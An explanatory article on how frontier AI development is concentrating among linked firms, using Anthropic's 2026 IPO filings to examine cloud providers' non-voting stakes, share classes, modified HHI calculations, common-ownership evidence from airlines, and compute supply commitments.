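# Concentration of Frontier AI Without a Single Chokepoint, and What It Means for Oversight

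## What concentration without a chokepoint means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and a frontier lab is an organisation able to train models at or near that level. Training them takes so much compute (chips, data centres and the power to run them) that few companies own enough or can pay for it. Over the past several years, some of those companies have bought shares in the labs, rented machines to them and resold their models, while building rival models of their own. "Concentration without a chokepoint" describes a possible result, in which the ability to build frontier AI gathers in a small group of linked firms, but regulating any single one of them would not undo the concentration.

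Anthropic, the San Francisco lab that develops the Claude models, is an unusually well-documented case because it had to publish its finances in October 2026 before it could sell shares to the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each an investor in Anthropic, a supplier, a reseller and a competitor. Amazon and Google invested over several deals, and Microsoft bought shares in a private sale alongside the stock-market debut in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). All three supply computing capacity under take-or-pay commitments, which means Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. They also resell Claude. A company with an Amazon cloud account, for example, can buy Claude through that account, and Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. In 2023 such sales through the three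 companies made up only 11% of Anthropic's revenue, but between January and June 2026 their share was 48%, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reported from the share prospectus. All three also develop AI models that compete with Claude.

None of them controls Anthropic. Its founders' company holds just over half of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

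### The firms and what each layer does

The industry has four main layers, and several companies work in more than one.

| Layer | What firms in it do | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Design the processors that train and run AI models | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon |
| Chip fabrication | Manufacture processors from those designs | Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) |
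| Cloud | Own data centres and rent out computing capacity | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Models | Train AI models and sell access to them | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon |

These layers are linked by investment as well as trade. The buyers in Anthropic's private share sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, the memory-chip maker Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, so companies in every layer beneath the lab now own part of it. Anthropic has also agreed to buy computing power from SpaceXAI, which also develops AI models. The lab needs wealthy partners because compute is its biggest cost. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, it spent $8.95 billion on chips, data centres and power between January and June 2026, more than half of its $16.3 billion in revenue.

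### Two senses of "chokepoint"

A chokepoint is a single firm or input that all frontier development depends on, so any action on it affects the whole field. People often use the word to mean different things, and much of the disagreement about AI concentration comes from confusing these meanings.

A chokepoint can be an input that nobody can replace. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the word this way and lists computing resources as "Chokepoint 1". Among firms, TSMC is the obvious candidate. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, and a shortage at a chip fabricator affects its customers whatever they had planned.

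The other is a company whose decisions bind the rest: if it raises prices, changes a safety rule or refuses a partner, everyone else has to follow. An irreplaceable supplier need not have that kind of power. A fabricator can starve a lab of chips, but it does not thereby decide what the lab trains, how the lab tests it or when the lab releases it. (It might acquire such power if a government told it to sell only to labs that met certain conditions. Then the decision would be the government's, and the fabricator would be the lever.)

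Chip fabrication can be a bottleneck even if no company runs the field. Chokepoints matter to regulators because they offer a way to reach everyone in the field. If one firm commands the field, obligations on that firm reach everyone. If an input is irreplaceable, whoever governs its sale can also reach everyone, though more crudely.

### Interest, influence and control

Economic interest, influence and control are different things. An economic interest is a claim on a company's profits and value. Control is the power to determine its strategic decisions, in law or in fact. Influence is an outsider's ability to sway those decisions without determining them. Under UK merger law, regulators can review a deal once it confers "material influence", which is a lower bar than control.

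Anthropic's share structure separates economic ownership from voting control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six co-founders together own about 10% of the company, and Amazon's economic stake before the listing was roughly 9%. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Non-voting shares like Amazon's belong mainly to what Anthropic calls "strategic business partners".

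Nasdaq's rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company", and the party that controls it isn't a cloud provider. The claim that nobody is in control applies to the field as a whole.

Influence is harder to establish. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms, that they could favour their own models over Claude, and that moving its computing work elsewhere would be "costly, time-consuming". A lab in that position has reasons to care what its suppliers want, whether or not they have votes. But companies list such risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. The warnings are good evidence that the opportunity for pressure exists, but not that Amazon or Google has ever used it.

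### What the standard measure counts

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. Take each firm's share of the market in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with 25% of the market each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. A single firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share, so four firms with 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 5,200 rather than 2,500.

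The formula counts every firm as independent, a limitation that bears directly on frontier AI. If two of the four equal firms merge, the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, and the index rises from 2,500 to 3,750. If one of the four instead buys a large non-voting stake in another, becomes its main supplier of computing power and sells half of that firm's output, the index stays at 2,500. That figure is right if the two firms still compete as hard as before and too low if they don't, which can't be determined from the shares alone.

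A concentration index also depends on what the shares measure. Chip sales, cloud revenue and the number of labs at the frontier would give three different indices for what people loosely call "the AI market".

### Where the idea came from

The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), described concentration without a chokepoint before the term existed. In April 2024 it identified an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments, all involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA worried that firms controlling critical inputs might restrict access to them, that incumbents might use their control of apps and platforms to distort customers' choices, and that partnerships among the big players could make existing market power worse. It also said that such partnerships can be good for competition.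 For example, a rich backer may fund a small rival lab that would otherwise not exist.

By October 2025 the deals had grown larger and odder. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of AMD's chips and to take a stake of up to 10% in AMD. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on data centres full of Nvidia's systems. OpenAI was buying services from Google's cloud, and Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest big partner, was running some of its products on Anthropic's models. Axios' *OpenAI's massive AMD deal* (2025) called the result an era of "mega-blobs", whose members still compete, "sorta". The journalist Steven Levy similarly wrote about "the Blob" in Wired. The Axios piece sometimes describes a handful of blobs and sometimes one giant entity, a difference that matters because a single blob would have no competitors.

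The phrase comes from Aishwarya Vaithyanathan, an analyst who tracks digital regulation. In *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (2026), she argued that a few firms can both own shares in and supply most of the labs capable of frontier work without any single relationship amounting to control. She wrote that the practical result "looks a lot like concentration without a chokepoint anyone can act on".

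She argues that this matters because fewer independent labs get built when the quickest route to capital and compute goes through the same three or four providers. For later entrants, the most credible backers are already partners of the labs they would have to beat. A supplier with access to billing records, and perhaps to board discussions, can also learn things about a competing lab's plans that an ordinary investor could not. And a lab chooses its infrastructure when it is young and nobody is reviewing the choice, then finds it hard to change later.

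Each step is plausible, but Vaithyanathan offers them as reasoning and does not count the labs that failed to appear. Her phrase also means only that regulators lack a single relationship on which existing merger law lets them act, which could be true even if one company mattered more than all the others combined.

### Three conditions that evidence could refute

To test the idea one needs a version that could turn out false. It comes to three conditions, and all of them have to hold:

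1. Few firms can reach the frontier.
2. Ties between the firms make them less independent than they look.
3. Removing or regulating any one firm, whether lab, investor or supplier, would leave the pattern standing.

The few-firms condition would fail if new labs kept reaching the frontier with money and compute from outside the existing group. It concerns who can build the models, not who decides how people use them. The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates these questions. It finds clear signs that development is concentrating and moderately strong evidence that the provision of AI services is too, but suggests that control looks more diffuse because a great many users shape how AI gets applied. Someone persuaded by that could accept all three conditions and still doubt that they matter much.

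Most of the argument is about the ties between companies. Google sells its own Gemini models and owns part of Anthropic, so when Claude does well, Google's stake gains value and its cloud gets more business, but Gemini faces a stronger rival. These incentives conflict, and no one can tell from ownership alone which is stronger. Reporting on an argument by the writer Lee Hepner, the Russian technology site iXBT wrote in *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026) that such links may weaken the incentive to compete on price, but that cross-investment alone does not prove that companies are deliberately holding back. Proof would have to come from their conduct, such as prices, refusals to supply or products they quietly dropped.

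"Independent" also has two senses here, since firms may make their own decisions and still depend on each other financially. Hepner's main thesis is that labs, cloud providers and chipmakers could all lose value together if expectations for AI profits fell sharply. That seems likely enough given how much they owe one another, but they could still compete fiercely in the meantime, so shared financial risk isn't evidence that competition has weakened.

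Testing the removal condition means considering the firms one at a time. If Google sold its Anthropic shares and stopped supplying it, Anthropic would be badly short of compute, but Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI would remain, as would the links between them. TSMC is the hard case because frontier training might stall everywhere without it. That would show that the field depends on TSMC, but it wouldn't make the field any less concentrated. The condition fails only if acting on one firm would change who can reach the frontier or how closely the firms there are tied to each other.

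Some of the conditions can hold without the others. A field with few firms and no ties between them is an ordinary oligopoly. If the ties all run back to one company, that company is the chokepoint and the removal condition is false.

### Why it is not a monopoly, a cartel or a merger

A monopoly is a single seller without close rivals. It is the easiest market structure for a regulator to target because there is only one company to break up or bind with rules. In frontier AI, several companies sell competing models, so a rule that applied only to Microsoft would not constrain Google or Amazon.

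In a cartel, rivals agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. The agreement is the offence, and ending it should restore competition. The web of ties between cloud providers and AI developers can grow denser without any agreement between rivals. Amazon and Google can each sign a contract with Anthropic for their own reasons, without consulting each other, so an investigator looking for collusion might not find any.

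A merger is a closer comparison, because it also works through ownership. But a merger brings companies under common control, usually in one transaction that an authority can examine and block. Stakes and supply contracts accumulate over years, and any one of them can stop short of control. Vaithyanathan recounts that the CMA found Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, yet did not find that it had control. Undoing a bad merger means selling off a company, whereas undoing this kind of concentration would mean unwinding many separate contracts. Most of these are lawful as far as anyone has shown, and some provide the computing capacity that a lab needs to compete at all.

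## Minority stakes: how part-ownership of a rival works without control

Buying part of a rival can bring a share of its profits and some say over its decisions. In frontier AI, the two have mostly been separate. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but cast none of its votes. Still, when they make decisions about their own models, they know that they will bear part of any loss to Anthropic.

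### Who owns what

Anthropic is the best-documented lab because it has listed its shares. In June 2026, Amazon still did not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owned (Fortune, 2026), but Anthropic's prospectus now gives that number. OpenAI is still private, though it is reportedly considering a listing in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

The Anthropic figures below come from *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the final prospectus of 19 November. The OpenAI figures come from *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026), a column that combines investors' disclosures with Siegler's own estimates. SpaceX is in the table because it absorbed Elon Musk's lab xAI in February 2026 and paid xAI's shareholders in SpaceX stock.

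| Lab | Holder | Stake | As of | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 23%, down from 27% | March 2026 | Estimate by Siegler |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 13%, if it completes its promised payments | March 2026 | SoftBank's disclosures, via Siegler |
| OpenAI | Amazon | 1.8% for the first $15 billion; 5.9% if it invests all $50 billion | March 2026 | Estimate by Siegler |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | About 4% | March 2026 | Estimate by Siegler |
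| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6%; 23.6% counting unconverted notes | November 2026 | Final prospectus, via Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | November 2026 | Final prospectus, via Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | 0.91%, from the private placement alone | November 2026 | Final prospectus, via Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | 0.09%, from the private placement alone | November 2026 | Calculated from share counts in Cape Fear Advisors |
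| SpaceX (xAI) | Google | Just under 10%, jointly with the fund manager Fidelity | January 2015 | SpaceX's announcement |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Nvidia | Size undisclosed; began as a stake in xAI | January 2026 | xAI's announcement |

The SpaceX rows show that the links exist, but little else. Google's percentage is more than a decade old, and SpaceX has issued many shares since then.

The table lists stakes in Anthropic of 0.91% for Nvidia and 0.09% for Microsoft, much smaller than the figures quoted earlier in the year. In March, Siegler credited Nvidia with 2.6% and Microsoft with 1.3%, which are their announced investments of $10 billion and $5 billion divided by Anthropic's valuation at the time, $380 billion. Nvidia then paid $10 billion in November at a far higher valuation and got 0.91%. Cape Fear Advisors think this purchase fulfilled the earlier promise, but say this is their own inference.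 The listed stakes are minimums, because either company may also have bought shares earlier without being named. As Asianet Newsable pointed out, Anthropic did not have to name most holders with less than 5%.

Microsoft is OpenAI's largest corporate investor but doesn't control it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the equity, while OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the board.

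### Amazon's 14.6% and its 12% cap

Published figures for Amazon's share of Anthropic run from about 8% to nearly 24%. The low figures date from before the listing. Siegler had already argued in March that they were faulty because they were worked out from gains Amazon had reported, and the prospectus supports him. Mint's *Explained* reported that Amazon's stake was capped at 12%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported a projected stake of 14.7%, or 23.8% if Amazon converted everything it could, based on the amended prospectus of 17 November. The final prospectus, which used the actual sale price, lowered these projections to 14.6% and 23.6%.

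Amazon can own 14.6% of Anthropic despite a 12% cap because it made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. The cap limits how many notes can become shares at any one time. Amazon could have waived it and "elected not to". At the offering, some of the notes converted into 293 million shares. The rest, which represent 1.55 billion shares, became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap.

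The 12% cap evidently applies to a larger number than the shares outstanding. Amazon's preferred stock alone turned into about 1.64 billion ordinary shares at the offering, or 12.4% of the 13.2 billion shares outstanding afterwards. A 12% cap on outstanding shares would therefore have prevented any of Amazon's notes from converting, yet some did. Most likely, the cap also counts shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' options. Amazon's total holding would be exactly 12% of about 16.1 billion shares. Anthropic's own broadest count, which includes every option and note, is 18.1 billion.

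The 23.6% figure better reflects Amazon's incentives, though. The notes have a face value of only $6.2 billion, but they convert into a fixed number of shares worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon and Anthropic both carry the notes on their books at well over $100 billion (at the end of September, Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion). Those valuations only make sense if both companies expect the notes to be worth roughly what the shares are worth. If Anthropic's stock falls by a tenth, Amazon loses on the unconverted notes much as it does on its shares.

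Google's stake is also capped, at 14.99%. Under its contract, Google would buy fewer shares if the full purchase would take it past a set threshold, and the rest of the money would go into a rollover note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Google stayed below its cap.

All these percentages have since changed slightly. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks running the sale had used their full option to buy 147 million additional shares. With the same holdings and a larger total, Amazon has about 14.5% and Google about 13.3%.

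### The $26 billion placement

Alongside the public offering, seven companies bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic stock privately. Google and Nvidia each paid $10 billion, and AMD paid $2.5 billion. Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft each paid $1 billion, and an investment arm of TSMC paid $500 million.

They paid $83 a share, the same price as the public. They had committed to amounts in dollars, so a higher price meant fewer shares, and together they received 313 million, or 2.37% of the company. Google's purchase used up an option it already had. AMD's counted towards an investment of up to $5 billion that it had promised in a July chip-supply agreement, so in that case at least, the investment and the supply deal were part of the same bargain.

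A 2.37% stake split among seven buyers would not normally matter much to competition. Six of the seven were new or small shareholders that mainly value Anthropic as a customer, and they probably bought the shares more to finance it than to influence it. Google is different because it sells a competing model and already owned 1.65 billion shares.

These investors also face different limits on selling. The placement buyers didn't agree to a lock-up, which is a promise to hold shares for a set period, although securities law restricts the resale of shares bought privately. Amazon did agree to one, and Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* reports that it will fully expire up to a year after the offering. For most of that time, Amazon can't respond to a conflict of interest by selling its stake.

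### Five classes of share

The founders' special share and the trust's power over the board belong to a system of five share classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
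| F | The founders' company (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The general vote includes electing the directors the trust doesn't choose. Class A holders share the remaining 49.9%, so they could not outvote the founders even if they all voted together. Unusually, employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), a review of the contracts Anthropic filed.

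Class N is larger than most coverage suggests. The amended filing projected that Amazon's stake, 14.7% of all stock, would make up 33.9% of Class N, which implies that about 43% of Anthropic's stock is non-voting. Google's figures imply the same share. Amazon and Google hold roughly two-thirds of the non-voting stock, so other holders have non-voting stock equal to about 15% of the company. The other placement buyers could account for at most 1.5 percentage points of that, and the public record doesn't identify who holds most of the rest.

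A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. So Google can never vote its Anthropic shares, but a pension fund that bought them from Google could. The restriction therefore depends on the kind of owner, which makes sense if the worry is that business partners will interfere. The structure also limits disclosure. Cape Fear Advisors observed that Anthropic's prospectus defines principal holders and related parties by their voting securities, so the company's largest relationships fall outside the sections meant to reveal them. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to Anthropic in its filings only as "a private company".

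### How a silent stake changes the owner's incentive

Suppose Google cuts the price of Gemini and wins customers who bring in $100 of profit, $40 of which would otherwise have gone to Anthropic. (The 40% is made up for the example. Economists estimate a closely related number, the diversion ratio, by asking where a product's customers would go if they left it.) Google's 13.4% share of Anthropic's $40 loss is 0.134 × $40, or $5.36, which leaves Google with $94.64 of its $100. With the 13.7% stake that the amended prospectus projected, Google's share of the loss would be about $5.50.

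Google still wants the customers, but suppose winning them would cost $96 in discounts and advertising. Without the stake, Google would make $4 and go ahead, but with the stake it would lose $1.36 and probably not bother. Over many such decisions, this leads to slightly higher prices or slightly less effort to compete, even if Google never speaks to anyone at Anthropic.

In general, the cost per $100 gained is 100 × stake × diversion. For Amazon, at its full exposure of 23.6% and the same 40% diversion, the cost is $9.44. If only a tenth of the profit would have gone to Anthropic, Google's cost falls to $1.34. The cost doesn't depend on the investor's size. At 40% diversion, Google loses $5.36 per $100 gained whether Alphabet is worth $3 trillion or $300 billion. The stake can therefore affect Google's behaviour even though it was worth only about 4% of Alphabet's market value at the offering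 prices, by Asianet Newsable's count. Senior managers might not think about a stake that small, but a manager who does the sums for a particular customer would still count the loss.

Siegler calls these investments "clear hedges" on the companies' own AI work. For example, when Google loses a customer to Anthropic, it gets some of the money back through its shares. He also says the stakes fall short of control "undoubtedly only" because a controlling position would attract regulators. The ownership caps are consistent with that explanation, but they could also reflect a lab's wish to stay independent.

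Some of the terms strengthen the lab's incentive to compete, even though the investor's may weaken. Google can condition up to $30 billion of further funding on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, which are redacted in the filed contracts. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to compete for sales, including against Google.

### The modified HHI

Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop, in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), extended the standard concentration index to cover cases like this. They separated two things that the ordinary HHI ignores. Let βᵢⱼ be investor i's share of firm j's profits, and let γᵢⱼ be its share of control over firm j. If a firm's managers weigh their owners' interests according to the control each owner has, then firm j ends up valuing a dollar of rival k's profit at

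λⱼₖ = (Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ) ÷ (Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ)

dollars of its own. The numerator measures how much firm j's controlling owners gain from the rival's profits, and the denominator how much they gain from firm j's. The modified index, or MHHI, adds a term for each pair of rivals:

MHHI = HHI + Σ λⱼₖsⱼsₖ, over every firm j and every rival k

Here, s is each firm's percentage market share. If nobody who controls a firm owns a stake in any of its rivals, every λ is zero and the MHHI equals the HHI.

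Take four labs with 25% of the market each, so that the HHI is 2,500. An investment fund owns 15% of lab A and 15% of lab B, with votes in proportion. Each lab's founders own 30% of their own lab, also with votes, and nothing of the other's. The remaining shares are spread among holders too small to affect the sums. Lab A's weight on lab B's profit is then

λ = (0.15 × 0.15) ÷ (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.0225 ÷ 0.1125 = 0.2

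Lab B puts the same weight on lab A. The two terms add 2 × 0.2 × 25 × 25 = 250, so the MHHI is 2,750. If the fund holds non-voting shares instead, its γ is zero in both labs, which makes the numerator zero and returns the index to 2,500. The fund would still like the two labs to compete less hard with each other, but in the model it has no way to make them.

Google's case works differently because Google is one of the competitors. It needs no votes at Anthropic to decide how to price Gemini. The weight it puts on Anthropic's profit is its share of that profit, 0.134, whether or not its shares carry votes. If each company has 25% of the market, this adds 0.134 × 25 × 25, or about 84 points, to the concentration index.

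| Situation, with four labs at 25% each | MHHI |
|---|---|
| No ownership ties | 2,500 |
| A fund owns 15% of two labs, with votes | 2,750 |
| The same fund, without votes | 2,500 |
| Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, without votes | 2,584 |
| Google and Anthropic merge | 3,750 |
| Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and has sole control | 7,248 |

The surprising result in the last row follows from the model. If Google alone ran Anthropic, it would gain 13.4 cents from each dollar Anthropic earned and a full dollar from each dollar it earned itself. Google would then have Anthropic give up as much as $7 of profit to add $1 to its own. O'Brien and Salop pointed out that control combined with a small financial interest can harm competition more than a full merger. Because Google's stake carries no votes, treating it as a merger overstates its effect several times over.

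In the textbook model behind the index, where firms sell the same product and choose how much to produce, the average profit margin is proportional to the MHHI. The 84-point increase from 2,500 to 2,584 would still raise margins by about 3%, for example from 25% of the price to 25.8%. A full merger would raise them by half if market shares didn't change.

The calculation assumes that control comes from votes. If a supplier can sway a lab by threatening to withhold compute, its γ is above zero regardless of its voting rights, and the true index is above 2,584. The formula also assumes that whoever has control wants money. Anthropic's trust chooses most of the board but has no financial stake, so the formula can't properly represent it.

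Some investors, including Amazon, have money in more than one lab. On the table's figures, counting the notes, Amazon would get at most 5.9 cents of each dollar that OpenAI earns and 23.6 cents of each dollar that Anthropic earns. It would therefore gain by steering business from OpenAI to Anthropic if it had any real say at OpenAI, but OpenAI's governance suggests it has little.

### What airline fares showed, and didn't

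The best-known test of the modified index is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), a study of US airlines from 2001 to 2014 by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu. Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard held blocks of shares in several competing airlines at once. The economists calculated the MHHI for each route from the funds' holdings and each airline's share of passengers, and compared it with average fares from a government sample of one in ten tickets.

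The study compared each airline's fares on a route with its own earlier fares there, as the overlap in ownership among competitors changed. Common ownership added more than 2,000 points to the concentration index on a typical route, ten times the increase at which US authorities then presumed a merger would strengthen market power. The study estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership.

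An airline's fortunes can affect both its fares and who buys its stock, so the researchers also looked for a change in ownership unrelated to the airline business. In 2009, BlackRock bought a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which combined the two firms' airline holdings. Fares rose more on routes where the purchase increased common ownership more.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), published in the same journal. Their main objection is that the term common ownership adds to the index, λⱼₖsⱼsₖ, includes market shares as well as ownership, and market shares on a route change when fares do. If an airline raises its fares and loses passengers to another, the index can change even though no fund has bought or sold a share. When they separated the components,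 they found that the correlation with fares came from market shares, not from ownership or control. They found little evidence that common ownership raised fares.

O'Brien himself argued in a 2017 paper with Pauline Kennedy, Minjae Song and Keith Waehrer that regressing prices on the MHHI can't reveal cause and effect. Using their own model of airline competition, they found no evidence that common ownership raised prices.

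The rebuttal is strong against the headline estimate because it explains where the correlation came from instead of just failing to reproduce it. The BlackRock result is harder to dismiss this way, although it comes from one event in one industry, just after a financial crisis. The 3% to 7% figure isn't a safe basis for claims about AI.

### How far either result carries over to AI labs

The airline dispute is about whether funds can influence managers. Nobody has fully explained how they would, since an index fund doesn't set fares and rarely tells airlines what to charge. Google's own managers price Gemini, and its accounts include the Anthropic stake, so it doesn't need to influence anyone else. The $5.36 would therefore still apply even if the rebuttal were entirely correct.

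*The Product Market Impact of Minority Stake Acquisitions* (Nain and Wang, 2018) found that prices and profit margins rose in US manufacturing industries after companies bought minority stakes in their competitors. Google's stake in Anthropic resembles those acquisitions, though most manufacturing industries grow more slowly than the AI industry.

The airline findings matter more for the ordinary funds now buying Anthropic shares. A research firm cited by Khaleej Times estimated that by the end of the year index-tracking funds would buy up to 30% of the shares offered, or between 2% and 3% of the company. Most of those funds also own shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and their Anthropic shares carry votes. But at Anthropic, unlike at most airlines, the founders have a majority of the general vote and the trust elects most of the board, so the formula would give these funds almost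 no weight.

Diversion from Anthropic to Google could be well below 40%, because the AI market is growing fast and many new customers weren't buying from anyone before. In a mature market, a new customer usually comes from a competitor. Shortages also weaken the effect. If Anthropic has more demand than it has computing power to serve, it loses little when a customer leaves, because another takes up the capacity. Google's stake would then barely reduce its incentive to compete until the shortage ends.

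Owning part of a rival can weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to invest in research. Part of the reason to spend billions on a better model is to take business from rivals, and an owner that shares in a rival's losses has somewhat less reason to spend. But labs also learn from each other's papers and products and hire each other's staff, so when Google discovers something, Anthropic may benefit, and Google now gets a share of that benefit. Ángel López and Xavier Vives model this trade-off in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (2019). They find that overlapping ownership reduces both research and output when little knowledge spills over, and increases both when a lot does. In between, firms do more research but sell less. Nobody has measured spillovers between frontier labs well enough to say which case applies, and they could easily differ between published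 research and trade secrets.

The stakes may affect behaviour in a way none of these models covers. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune, and by December its full claim was worth 13.6% of Amazon's market value, by Protos' calculation. A company with that much exposure to a rival's share price might hesitate to announce a model that beats the rival's. It might also accept a small fall in that price if its own business gained more. Hesitation seems more plausible for Amazon than for Google, because Amazon's exposure is larger and its own models have been less successful.

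An airline-style study isn't possible yet. Airlines offered thousands of routes, 14 years of fares and owners that changed from quarter to quarter. AI has a handful of labs, most large customers negotiate prices in private, and each new model changes what a customer is paying for, so a 3% effect on margins would be too small to detect. A narrower test would compare the discounts Google offers different customers. Google has a large stake in Anthropic and no disclosed stake in OpenAI, so if ownership affects its pricing, it should offer smaller discounts to customers considering Claude than to similar customers considering ChatGPT. A competition authority could check this by asking Google for its sales records.

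## Chips and cloud: how supply contracts tie labs to investors and rivals

Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they rent it much of the computing capacity it runs on. This gives them a second source of income from the lab, and possibly some of the influence that their shares don't give them. Part of the money they invest also comes back to them as sales.

### One dollar through the loop

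Suppose a cloud provider pays a lab $1 for new shares. The lab spends the dollar renting the provider's machines, and the provider records $1 of revenue. If the machines cost 60 cents to run (an invented figure), the provider has in effect bought $1 of shares for 60 cents. When later investors pay more for the lab's shares, the provider records a gain on the shares it already holds, although it receives no cash. Better financial results make it easier for the provider to raise money and invest again.

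The gains can be larger than the sales. Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion of unrealised gains of this kind in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's accounts that the company valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion by the end of September, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. The rise in Anthropic's valuation gave Amazon a paper profit, but Anthropic recorded a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion over nine months because the notes it owes Amazon had become more valuable.

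Some contracts tie investment to purchases of computing capacity. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion in further financing, to be released $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The US Federal Trade Commission found a similar link in earlier deals. Shishene Jing, who worked on the commission's inquiry, wrote in a 2026 analysis for the competition-policy site ProMarket that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic came, in practice, with commitments to spend on the investor's cloud.

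Amazon's and Google's investments could cover only part of what Anthropic has promised to spend with them, though critics call these "circular deals", as Hindustan Times noted. Amazon's investments, past and promised, come to about $33 billion, or 30% of its $110 billion minimum. (Mint counts $13 billion invested and $20 billion to come, while Bloomberg counts $18 billion and $15 billion.) Google's come to about $43 billion, or 35% of its $121.3 billion minimum. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other shareholders. So far, revenue from customers has covered the computing bill, but other costs left Anthropic with an operating loss in the first half of 2026.

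### What Anthropic must pay and what it may pay

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments ranged from $518 billion to $900.9 billion in autumn 2026. The lower figure comes from a September draft of the prospectus and covers six partners. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported that about 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That share matches the commitments to the three cloud providers and Broadcom. The rest was $84.5 billion for SpaceX, which Anthropic could largely cancel, and an expected $20 billion for AMD. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) attributed the higher figure to the latest filing, which includes many more deals.

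*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) compiled most of the terms below from the October filing. The minimum for Google is the higher figure from the November amendment, reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is an AI chip that Google designs.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic needs less |
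|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It owes the full minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It owes the full minimum |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | It owes the full minimum |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases | It owes the full rent |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | It can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
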